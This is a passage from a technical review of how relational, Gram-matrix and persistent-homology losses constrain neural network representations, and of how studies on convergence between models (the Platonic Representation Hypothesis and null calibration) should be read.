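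The method also steadily reduces the weight of the distance loss to zero during training, so the teacher's geometry guides the early stages and the student can depart from it later. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but using the template to read the finished network would require keeping the loss in place until the end of training.

*Relational Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2019) also drops the absolute size. It divides every distance by the average distance in the batch, separately for student and teacher, and penalises differences between the two models' scaled distances with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. A second loss compares the cosine of the angle at j in the two models, for every three items i, j and k.

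Constraining angles fixes almost the same thing as constraining distances. Unless all the points lie on one line, the angles of all the triangles determine the ratios of all the distances. The two losses weigh errors differently, since moving a point slightly can greatly change an angle it forms with a close neighbour while barely changing any distance. Park and colleagues found that the angle loss often trained faster and gave better results.

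In image retrieval on Cars 196, a dataset of car photographs, a student outperformed its larger teacher. The score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour is in the same category. The teacher, with 512-dimensional outputs, scored 77.2. The student, with 128-dimensional outputs, scored 68.8 when it learned from labels and 82.5 when it learned only from the distances and angles between the teacher's outputs. On bird photographs, the student scored slightly below its teacher.

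A student that beats its teacher at retrieval hasn't copied the teacher's geometry exactly. If all the distances between test images had the same ratios in both models, every image would have the same nearest neighbour and the retrieval scores would be identical. Relational training helped on this dataset, but the retrieval score doesn't measure how well the student matched the template. The student also did much worse than the teacher on other kinds of images, which the loss had not constrained.

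For classification, the advantage disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy was 71.3 per cent without distillation, 73.0 with the relational losses and 74.3 with ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's class probabilities. Using both gave 74.7. Park and colleagues advise against using relational losses alone on the output of a classifier. Swapping two classes' coordinates in that layer preserves all distances but makes the network confuse the two classes. Relations nevertheless became a standard target, and surveys such as *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) list relation-based distillation as a separate type.

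### Matching the patches of one image

Items in a relational template can also be parts of a single input. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *Spatial Gram Alignment for Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, to produce very large images. A frozen vision model supplies a feature vector for each of N patches of a training image. A small trainable layer, the projection, maps Flux's features for the same patches into a space of the same width. After scaling all vectors to length 1, they compute the two Gram matrices, G for Flux and G* for the vision model, and add the loss

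(1/N²) ‖G − G*‖².

At a resolution of about 2,000 pixels, the extra loss helped slightly with two of the three vision models. The measure is gFID, a statistical comparison of generated and real images that is lower when they are more alike. Fine-tuning without the extra loss gave 39.49. Adding the loss lowered the score to 38.57 with SAM2 and 39.39 with DINOv3, but raised it to 39.75 with DINOv2. At about 4,000 pixels, the loss lowered the score from 151.95 to between 146 and 148 with all three models. That test used only 195 images, so small differences in its scores mean little.

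The gap is much larger in the comparison with fixed coordinates. An existing method, direct matching, trains each projected patch vector to point in the same direction as the vision model's vector for that patch. With a weight of 0.1 on this loss, gFID was 55.24, worse than Flux's 50.57 before any fine-tuning, and with a weight of 1 it was 274.81. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the strictness of direct matching. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because two different losses with the same weight aren't necessarily equally strong. They report only these two weights for direct matching, so a smaller weight might have done no harm.

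Zhang and colleagues also state three propositions about what the Gram loss fixes and leaves free. Two follow from the lemma on Gram matrices: rotating or reflecting all of an image's projected features together does not change the loss, so it is zero for a whole equivalence class, while direct matching has zero loss for only one arrangement.

Under the remaining proposition, a small but nonzero loss keeps the eigenvalues of G close to those of G*. Such a loss also keeps the set of patterns belonging to the k largest eigenvalues of G close to the corresponding set for G*, provided there is a gap δ between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. Taken together, the sines of the angles between the two sets are at most 2‖G − G*‖/δ.

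For the ring of months, the Gram matrix has two eigenvalues of 6, and the other ten are zero. One of the two main patterns might separate winter from summer and the other spring from autumn. For k = 2 the gap is 6, so if ‖G − G*‖ is 0.3, the bound on the sines is 0.1 and the two patterns together are nearly fixed. For k = 1 there is no gap, so the bound gives no information about which pattern comes first, as expected for a ring with no preferred starting month.

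Zhang and colleagues note that the propositions concern the projected features. The projection is trainable and need not be a rotation, so it can stretch some directions of Flux's activations and discard others. A low loss therefore shows that a simple readout of Flux has the vision model's geometry, but Flux's activations themselves may not. The loss also compares patches only within an image, so even at zero loss each image could have its own rotation. The same can happen across batches when Procrustes alignment solves for a new Q for each batch.

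DINOv3, one of the three vision models, was itself trained with a Gram loss. This technique, called Gram anchoring, takes its target from the model itself instead of from another model. Zhang and colleagues regard earlier uses of such losses as largely empirical. The freedom to rotate and the bound for small losses also apply to Gram anchoring, because the proofs require only that the loss be the squared difference between Gram matrices.

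### Which pairs to compare

A table of pairwise relations for n items has n(n − 1)/2 entries. This number is manageable within an image. A grid of 32 × 32 patches has about 524,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues computed the loss on a batch of four images in 0.006 seconds, slightly less time than direct matching took. But a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs of images.

The usual solution is to compare only items in the same batch. Park and colleagues use every pair and triplet in the batch. A batch of 128 has 8,128 pairs, and its triplets form more than a million angles. McClure and Kriegeskorte sample pairs at random, taking 500 of the 4,950 pairs in a batch of 100 and 406 of the 8,128 in a batch of 128.

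One pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128 covers about 3.2 million pairs, or a quarter of one per cent of all pairs. Most pairwise distances are redundant, however. Fixing n points in d dimensions up to rotation and shift takes at least nd − d(d + 1)/2 distances, which for 50,000 images and 512 dimensions is about 25 million, or 2 per cent of all pairs. With fewer, some points could still move without changing any of the measured distances. Several passes with newly shuffled batches can supply enough pairs, though the network's activations change between passes. The alternative is to measure every item against the same few hundred anchors, as relative representations do.

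How to weight the pairs is also a choice. If all pairs count equally, large distances dominate a squared loss because they tend to have large errors. Kornblith and colleagues describe a version of CKA that can emphasise small distances instead, though it gave similar results to ordinary CKA in most of their experiments.

*Graph Your Own Prompt* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a target similarity for each pair of images. The target is the cosine between the network's predicted class probabilities for the two images if they have the same label, and zero otherwise. The method compares this target with the cosine between the images' activations at several layers, after replacing negative cosines with zero. On photographs of cats and dogs, accuracy rose from 98.1 to 99.8 per cent.

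The loss still includes pairs of images from different classes, although Ding and colleagues describe the zeros as discarding misleading relations between classes. It therefore pushes these images apart until they are separated by at least 90 degrees. At zero loss, this would hold even for similar classes such as cats and dogs. That may be harmless for a classifier, but a template meant for readers should leave such pairs out of the sum or give them targets that reflect how similar the classes are.

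The method can also weight whole layers, each in proportion to exp(−loss). This favours the layers that already match best, although the paper's explanation describes the opposite. The loss is a sum over all pairs in the batch, so the weights can become extreme. If one layer has a loss of 100 and another 110, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, which is left almost unconstrained.

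## What does a constraint on topology fix?

Persistent homology, the standard method for describing topology in data, also starts from the table of pairwise distances. It keeps only the few distances at which clusters merge or loops appear or fill in. A template built from these distances leaves free most of what the full table would fix.

### Clusters, loops and the spanning tree

To build a Vietoris–Rips filtration, we start with separate points and raise a distance threshold from zero. We join two points with an edge when the threshold reaches the distance between them, and we fill in a triangle once it has all three edges. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) describes this filtration and surveys the ways to train with it.

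In dimension 0, we record each threshold at which two clusters merge. In dimension 1, we record the threshold at which a loop of edges appears (its birth) and the one at which triangles fill it in (its death). These numbers form the persistence diagram. The diagram depends only on the distances between points, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the points doesn't change it, but doubling all the distances doubles every number.

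Suppose points A, B, C and D lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. A and B merge at threshold 1, and C joins them at 2. At threshold 3 we draw an edge from A to C, but they are already in the same cluster, so nothing merges. D joins the cluster at threshold 4.

The edges that merge clusters, here AB, BC and CD, form the minimum spanning tree, which connects all n points using n − 1 edges with the smallest total length. When an edge merges two clusters, no shorter edge leads out of either of them. A spanning tree without this edge must leave the cluster by another edge that is at least as long, so replacing that edge with this one never makes the tree longer. In *A round-up of topology-based papers at ICML 2020*, Rieck tells readers who don't know the dimension-0 construction to think of a minimum spanning tree.

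If we move the four points to 0, 1, 4 and 20, the spanning edges are still AB, BC and CD. Their lengths change from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 16.

The seven days of the week, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, are an example of a loop. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are separated by 1.56, and days three steps apart by 1.95. When the distance threshold reaches 0.87, all the neighbours join and a loop appears. At 1.56, triangles fill in between any three consecutive days, but the middle stays open because the sides of a triangle around the centre must cover seven steps in total, and three sides of two steps cover only six. At 1.95, sides can span three steps, and the loop vanishes. Dimension 0 alone can't distinguish this ring from seven points in a row with the same spacing, because both have six merges at 0.87.

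The loop remains under moderate stretching. If we make the ring one and a half times as long in the direction of Monday, the loop lasts from 1.28 to 2.08. But if we make it ten times as long, the main loop lasts only from 8.46 to 8.64, which would be hard to tell from noise.

Carrière and colleagues also state a stability theorem. If no pairwise distance changes by more than ε, births and deaths move by at most ε, and only features that last no longer than 2ε can appear or vanish. The weekday loop lasts 1.08, so it survives if each distance changes by less than 0.54.

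### Which point is which

The persistence diagram doesn't record which point is which. If we rearrange the days of the week around a circle from calendar order to Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday, they still occupy the same seven positions, so the diagram doesn't change. There are 360 ways to order seven days on a ring, not counting rotations and reflections, and all of them give the same diagram. Researchers have found weekday rings in language models, but the diagram alone couldn't show that the days are in calendar order.

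We can instead specify which pairs of points the minimum spanning tree joins, which requires a correspondence between the template's points and the activations. This target rules out the scrambled week, because its tree joins Monday to Wednesday. It allows any distances that leave the tree unchanged, so it doesn't even fix nearest neighbours. For example, B is closer to A when A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, but closer to C when they are at 0, 2 and 3. The tree joins A to B and B to C in both cases. In a perfectly even ring of seven points, any six of the seven sides form a minimum spanning tree, so a template for weekdays should accept any of these trees.

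The strictest target specifies the labelled edges and their lengths. The only other requirement is that every other pair of points be at least as far apart as the longest edge on the tree path between them. For 50,000 images in 512 dimensions, this target sets 49,999 distances, while fixing the arrangement up to rotation and shift takes roughly 25 million.

The table shows which arrangements satisfy each target when the template has A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 3 and 7.

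| Target | Moved to 0, 1, 4 and 20 | B and C swapped | Bent into (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagram | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled spanning edges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled edges with lengths | No | No | Yes |

The diagram and the labelled edges discard different information, so neither is stricter than the other. Adding lengths to the labelled edges fixes the diagram in dimension 0 but not in dimension 1. For example, we can cut the weekday ring between Sunday and Monday and straighten it into a row, which removes the loop without changing the length of any of the six remaining edges.

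### Autoencoders that preserve the spanning tree

Moor, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Autoencoders*, use labelled edges with lengths as a training target. An extra loss compares distances between the inputs x with distances between the autoencoder's compressed vectors z. If T_X and T_Z are the spanning trees of the two sets of points, the dimension-0 loss is

½ Σ_{(i,j) in T_X} (dˣᵢⱼ − dᶻᵢⱼ)² + ½ Σ_{(i,j) in T_Z} (dˣᵢⱼ − dᶻᵢⱼ)².

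The first sum alone would allow the points to fold over one another. Suppose the inputs A, B, C and D are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 and their compressed points are at 0, 1, −1 and 3. AB, BC and CD still have lengths 1, 2 and 4, so the first sum is zero. But A and C are now 1 apart instead of 3, and B and D are 2 apart instead of 6. Both pairs are edges of the new spanning tree, so the second sum penalizes the fold and the loss is ½(2² + 4²) = 10.

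When both sums are zero, the two sets of points share a minimum spanning tree with the same edge lengths. T_X has the same total length among the compressed points as among the inputs, so T_Z can't be longer than T_X. By the same argument, T_X can't be longer than T_Z. Their total lengths are therefore equal, so each tree is a minimum spanning tree for both sets. If no two distances within a set are equal, there is only one such tree.

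This loss is still zero when the network straightens a ring into a row. *Topological Autoencoders++* (2025) extends the method to loops.

Moor and colleagues compute the loss on small batches and prove that a batch's topology approximates that of the whole dataset. But a batch's tree has different edges, because it can directly join two images that are far apart in the full tree if the batch contains none of the images between them. Each new batch of 128 images constrains 127 pairs, most of which are not edges of the full tree. Over a long training run, the loss therefore acts more like a constraint on ordinary distances than its definition for a single set of points suggests.

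### Comparing models with labelled points

Barannikov and colleagues proposed representation topology divergence (RTD) in 2021 to compare two models' activations for the same inputs. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, the method first divides each model's distances by their 90th percentile, which removes differences in overall size. It then compares two graphs at each distance threshold. One joins inputs that are within the threshold in the first model, and the other joins inputs that are within it in either model. If the second graph has fewer clusters, the second model connects inputs that are separate in the first. The score is the total length of the threshold ranges over which this happens.

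For example, take the points A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 3 and 7 and a copy with B and C swapped, without rescaling. Between thresholds 1 and 2, the first arrangement has three clusters, {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The swapped copy joins A and C, so the combined graph has only two, {A, B, C} and {D}. The first arrangement and the combined graph have the same number of clusters at all other thresholds, so the score is 1, although the persistence diagrams of the two arrangements are identical.

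A count of clusters can still miss differences when many distances are equal. All the days merge at 0.87 in the calendar ring and the scrambled ring above, and in the combined graph, so the cluster count would give a score of zero even though no two days are neighbours in both rings. Real activations rarely have so many equal distances.

By default, the method averages over 10 random subsets of 500 inputs. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reviews tests on image classifiers in which the divergence between a network's current and final activations fell during training. The divergence between trained models also correlated with how often their predictions disagreed, though according to the survey this needs more experiments.

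*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) criticises RTD because it has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, so a value of 5 means little without other values to compare it with. The paper proposes a symmetric version and a normalised similarity score. RTD can serve as a loss because each range it adds up begins and ends at a distance between two particular points.

### Few critical edges, sudden jumps and high cost

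A birth or death in the diagram is the distance between two points, so its gradient moves only those two points, along the line between them. In dimension 0 this is a mild restriction, because the spanning tree reaches every point. A loop's birth and death together depend on at most four points. Carrière and colleagues tried to enlarge the cavity inside a 35,947-point three-dimensional model of a rabbit, using gradients from random subsets of 100 points. Each step moved about four points, and there was no visible change after 200 rounds.

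The gradient can also jump. The stability theorem limits how far births and deaths move, but it doesn't guarantee that the same edges keep producing them. In a nearly even ring of weekdays, a tiny movement can change which edge the spanning tree leaves out, and the loss then moves different points. In *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers*, Wong, Lee and Yan (2025) consider this a serious problem in adversarial training, where two networks compete and the loss constantly changes.

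Finding clusters takes little computation because it only requires sorting the pairwise distances. Finding loops also requires triangles, and 1,000 points form about 166 million of them. In the worst case, the time to find loops grows with the cube of the total number of points, edges and triangles.

Carrière and colleagues compare several remedies on a ring of 100 points with one outlier near the centre. The aim was to make the loop more prominent. The table gives the time for 20 steps.

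| Method | What it changes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Moves only the critical points | 0.55 |
| Stratified | Combines gradients from both sides of nearby jumps | 4.55 |
| Big-step | Also changes the edges and triangles that would otherwise take over the critical role | 62.1 |
| Diffeomorphic | Spreads the movement of the critical points smoothly to those around them | 0.64 |

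The big-step method came close to the best arrangement in fewer than 10 steps, but it was over 100 times slower than the ordinary gradient. On the rabbit, the diffeomorphic method gave satisfactory results, but each step took about as long as computing ten ordinary gradients. Combining it with averaging over several subsets reduced the loss most per step. In these tests, the points could move freely in two or three dimensions, unlike a network's activations, so the ranking may not carry over to networks.

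Wong and colleagues avoid computing the full diagram by drawing many tiny subsets, with two points each for dimension 0 and four for dimension 1. Four points can have at most one loop, and its birth and death can be computed directly from each point's distances to the other three. The birth is the largest of the four second-longest distances, and the death is the smallest of the four longest. If the death isn't later than the birth, there is no loop. For the corners of a square with side 1, the birth is 1 and the death is √2.

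The training loss compares the distribution of these births and lifetimes in two sets of points. Wong and colleagues prove that its gradient is continuous when the data have smooth densities. For 512 points, 100 steps took under 1 second with up to 2,048 subsets, while full persistence diagrams took 10.4 seconds.

They also trained an image generator with this loss and used features from its discriminator network to classify handwritten digits. With 200 labelled images, accuracy was 96.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent without the loss. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from topology. A subset of two points has a single merge, at the distance between them, so the dimension-0 part of the loss only compares the distributions of pairwise distances. The loss also doesn't depend on which point is which, so if it were used as a template, the scrambled week would satisfy it.

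### Topology in language models

Persistent homology can track changes in a language model without influencing its training. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At regular intervals during training, they computed persistence diagrams of the activations for 750 prompts. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, the loops changed more in the first third of training than when the researchers shuffled the checkpoints.

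Simpler measures, such as the average position and the mean pairwise distance, also showed the early change. They soon returned to baseline while the diagrams of loops kept changing, so persistent homology added some information. But because these diagrams are unlabelled, they can't show whether prompts exchanged places.

Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a spanning tree in training itself. Their trajectory topology loss is an addition to ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, where a model learns to reproduce a reference answer to each prompt. For every batch, the method

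1. averages the last-layer activations over each prompt, and the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) over each reference answer;
2. builds the minimum spanning tree of all these points and keeps the edges that join a prompt to an answer, which Pan and colleagues call bridges;
3. takes the direction from prompt to answer along each bridge and compares it with the direction from the prompt's average activation to the model's own average activation over the answer tokens.

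The loss is one minus the cosine between these two directions, averaged over the bridges. The tree only selects the pairs, and no gradient passes through that selection, so the loss doesn't train the activations towards any particular topology. A bridge may also connect a prompt to the answer to a different prompt. Such mismatches could explain a failure Pan and colleagues observed, in which unusual requests drew answers resembling common ones from the training data.

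The points in the tree come from the last layer and the input embeddings. If these two groups lie far apart, the prompts all merge with one another, and so do the answers, before the groups meet. The tree then has only one bridge, and the loss affects one prompt per batch. Pan and colleagues describe counting the bridges but don't report the counts.

The experiments test the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with controls that choose the answer for each prompt in other ways. A separate model trained on human preferences computes the reward score, and the win rate is the share of comparisons won against the model without the extra loss.

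| Answer that sets the direction | Reward score | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no extra loss) | 64.2 | – | 68.5% |
| A random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| The prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| The nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 70.5% |
| The answer across a bridge | 67.8 | 58.4% | 71.8% |

The nearest-answer control, which uses no topology, achieves 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained in reward score. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining point to the global structure of the spanning tree. They report improvements that are statistically significant when they resample the prompts, but each result comes from a single training run, and resampling the prompts doesn't account for variation between runs.

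The strength of the loss could also matter. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the bridge method's score by 0.9 points, almost as much as its lead over the nearest-answer control. Pan and colleagues report results at different weights only for the bridge method. The nearest-answer rule also applies to every prompt, while the tree may select only a few. A fairer control would use the same number of pairs and tune the weight separately.

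On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the bridge method raised the reward score from 61.2 to 64.1, but Pan and colleagues give no results for the other ways of choosing answers on this model. The extra loss slowed training by about 5 per cent. The overhead grows with batch size, reaching 19 per cent for batches of 64.

A second method from the same paper applies to training on pairs of better and worse answers. It aligns the change in activations from the worse answer to the better one with a direction chosen for the topic. This alignment raised the score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 84.5 to 87.2 without using persistent homology. Adding spanning-tree bridges raised the score only slightly further, to 87.4.

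## Which of these classes matches the convergence that exists?

Symmetry arguments can't determine what separately trained models share, so researchers have measured it. Much of the work since 2024 tests one claim about how models converge.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training task or type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text both reflect the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same relations between the things in it. They gave three reasons to expect this: fewer solutions work for a model that has to do many tasks, larger models are more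 likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions.

To test the idea, they gave captioned images to pairs of models. A vision model processed the images, a language model processed the captions, and they counted how many nearest neighbours each item had in common in the two models. If N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in the activations X, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is

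mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

For example, take the points A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, with k = 1. Moving them to 0, 1, 4 and 20 leaves every nearest neighbour the same, so the overlap is 1. Swapping B and C changes all four nearest neighbours, so the overlap is 0.

Huh and colleagues (2024) found that language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. They and several later studies also reported convergence in global measures such as CKA. But the highest overlap between vision and language in the 2024 paper was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

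### Why bigger models look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's size can raise its similarity scores with another model even if the two have nothing in common.

One cause is width. Suppose two models' activations on n inputs are independent and have variance 1 in every direction. Each entry of the covariance matrix between them should be zero, but in a finite sample its expected square is 1/(n − 1). The matrix has one entry for each pair of dimensions, so its squared entries add up to d_X d_Y/(n − 1) on average. CKA is built from this sum, which is why its chance value grows roughly as d/n when d is small compared with n. For two different widths, the earlier approximation, d/(n + d), becomes

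√(d_X d_Y / ((n + d_X)(n + d_Y))).

With 1,024 inputs and a vision model of width 1,024, chance CKA is about 0.50 for a language model of the same width and 0.67 for one of width 8,192. The effect is smaller for real activations, but wider models still tend to score higher. Width also inflates the score when two models have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of inputs and normally distributed activations, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even if the true value is much lower.

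The mKNN score expected by chance doesn't depend on width. With n inputs, each of a point's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in an unrelated model, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is also k/(n − 1). For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 3,200 about 3.6. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score high by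 chance.

### Shuffling the correspondence

Null calibration estimates both effects from the models themselves. For a set of images and captions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, apply the same shuffle to all the language model's layers, and find the highest score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
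3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling preserves each model's geometry, so the threshold reflects the model's real width and the spread of its activations. Rescaling turns a CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65 into 0.14, and an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.015 into 0.15. Unrelated models score above zero at most 5 per cent of the time, provided the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one film, the shuffle has to take the groups into account.

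A positive calibrated score shows only that two models are more alike than unrelated models, which the shuffled data represent. Two models that agree only on which captions are about sport and which are about politics would get a positive score, so the score doesn't show agreement on fine detail.

### What remains between images and text

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

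| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, debiased by a formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs with vision models from the DINOv2 family, because shuffling takes a lot of computation for this measure. On those pairs, the correlation for CKA falls from 0.92 to 0.31. The same broad pattern appeared with videos in place of images.

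Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with exactly the same geometry also have the same neighbours.

There is strong evidence that the neighbourhood trend isn't an artefact of size. It is less clear that the global trend is absent, because two corrections of the same measure leave correlations of 0.45 and −0.01. The strength of any remaining global trend is therefore uncertain.

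These correlations measure whether similarity grows with capability, not how much similarity there is. Models of every size could be equally similar, and a template could still rely on the geometry they share. All 204 pairs had both a significant CKA and a significant mKNN. The flat trend is evidence against similarity growing with capability, but it doesn't rule out a template defined up to rotation.

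Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA giving weight only to very small distances showed no agreement for most pairs of models after calibration. This test may have been too strict to detect agreement. At its narrowest setting, two activations 0.5 apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. If activations have length 1, as in the procedure Huh and colleagues introduced, almost every off-diagonal entry in the similarity table is then close to zero, which leaves little to compare.

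The choice of items also matters. A caption leaves out most of what is in an image, so even two perfect models would place some items differently. Templates for concepts such as months use averages over many inputs, and this averaging should cancel much of the mismatch. All the language models in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

### Relations or distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and records only which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) separates these two differences on the same 204 pairs of models.

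Their global measure of relations uses the minimum spanning tree, which contains the edges that merge clusters in persistent homology. If T_X and T_Y are the trees of two models, the spanning-edge overlap is the share of edges they have in common,

|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

In the example with B and C swapped, the edges AB, BC and CD become AC, CB and BD. Only the edge between B and C is in both sets, so the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap by chance is 2/n for n items, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items, whatever the models' width.

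After calibration, spanning-edge overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with mKNN across the pairs was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence in relations extends from local neighbourhoods to global structure.

However, the two measures overlap by construction. The edge from any point to its nearest neighbour belongs to the spanning tree, because it is the shortest edge connecting that point to the rest. Each such edge can be the nearest-neighbour edge for at most two points, so at least half of the tree's edges join a point to its nearest neighbour. In the example with A, B, C and D, all three edges do. A high correlation with mKNN is therefore unsurprising. You et al. acknowledge that individual edges need not be long. Counting only the edges that join large clusters would be a better test of global agreement.

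They then require distances to agree as well. After dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile, they give every shared neighbour or edge the weight

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where τ is now a tolerance rather than a threshold. The table gives the remaining alignment as a percentage of the alignment without weights, and the number of significant pairs out of 204. The second column gives the weight of a relation whose lengths in the two models differ by 10 per cent.

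| Tolerance | Weight at a 10% difference | Alignment, neighbours | Alignment, spanning edges | Significant pairs, neighbours | Significant pairs, spanning edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

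Some of the fall is built into the measure, since a lower tolerance reduces the weight of every distance that doesn't match exactly. The scores for neighbours are close to the 86, 38 and 6 per cent we would get at the first three tolerances if the differences between the logarithms of the two distances followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.165. So a fall to under 6 per cent is compatible with distances that typically differ by only 15 to 20 per cent. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages of calibrated scores, and the best pair of layers can change with the tolerance. Agreement this close might also be unimpressive, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

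The trend with capability is more informative, because multiplying all the scores by the same number can't change their order. You et al. calculated rank correlations between size and alignment within each model family. As they tightened the tolerance, the correlations fell for both local and global relations, and permutation tests confirmed that this was unlikely to be due to chance.

Noise can also flatten a trend. At the strictest tolerances, the score depends on a few distances that happen to be almost identical, so the comparison is most reliable at tolerances loose enough for many relations to count. For neighbours, the average rank correlation with language-model size falls from 0.91 without weights to 0.74 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.38 at 0.1, while the correlation with vision-model size goes from 0.76 to 0.78 and 0.71. For spanning edges, the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.39 over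 the same range for language-model size, and from 0.89 to 0.72 for vision-model size. At moderate tolerances, therefore, it is mainly the trend with language-model size that weakens.

When distances have to agree to within about 0.01 per cent, 183 pairs are still significant, but this doesn't mean that the models share such precise distances. Shuffling destroys most of the shared neighbours as well as the agreement between their distances. Real pairs therefore have many more neighbours in common than shuffled ones, and so more distances that match by coincidence. A test of distances alone would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

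The drop to 82 pairs for spanning edges may also occur because trees offer far fewer chances for a close match. With 1,024 items, mKNN compares 10,240 neighbours, but each tree has only 1,023 edges. You et al. found much the same fall in alignment when they used cosine similarities instead of distances, when they used another approximation of distance, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

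### Pairs of language models

The studies above compare vision with language, but a template for language models needs to match what those models share with one another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models, from older encoders and GPT-2 to recent versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. It uses a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that correlates the ranks of all distances between sentences. Gröger and colleagues found that the chance value of RSA stays near zero at any width, and Wu and Khosla use only the penultimate layer in their main analyses, so neither width nor the choice of layers should inflate their result.

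The average rank correlation on web text was about 0.53. If the ranks follow a roughly normal pattern, two models match about 68 per cent of the time on which of two pairs of sentences is further apart, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So language models share a coarse global geometry but differ on a large share of comparisons.

Wu and Khosla then gave weight only to pairs of sentences that are close together in at least one model. The correlation was about 0.31 for the nearest 20 per cent of sentences and fell to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5 per cent. Wu and Khosla point out that this result and the Aristotelian hypothesis can both be true. They measure how well models agree on distances within a neighbourhood, while Gröger and colleagues measure whether agreement on which items belong to it grows with capability.

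The value of 0.10 also probably understates local agreement. Distances between close neighbours vary little, which lowers any correlation. The selection also includes pairs that are close in only one of the two models, which can push the correlation below zero. In an artificial example by Wu and Khosla, where models share the positions of clusters but not the arrangement within them, the local score is −0.16.

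The content of the shared geometry matters as much as its strength. Another experiment correlated distances between original sentences in one model with distances between original and altered sentences in the other. Changing "nobody" to "a person" lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, but swapping the people in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed it. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. A template based on this geometry could help a reader recognise topics, words and negation, but it might not show who did what to whom.

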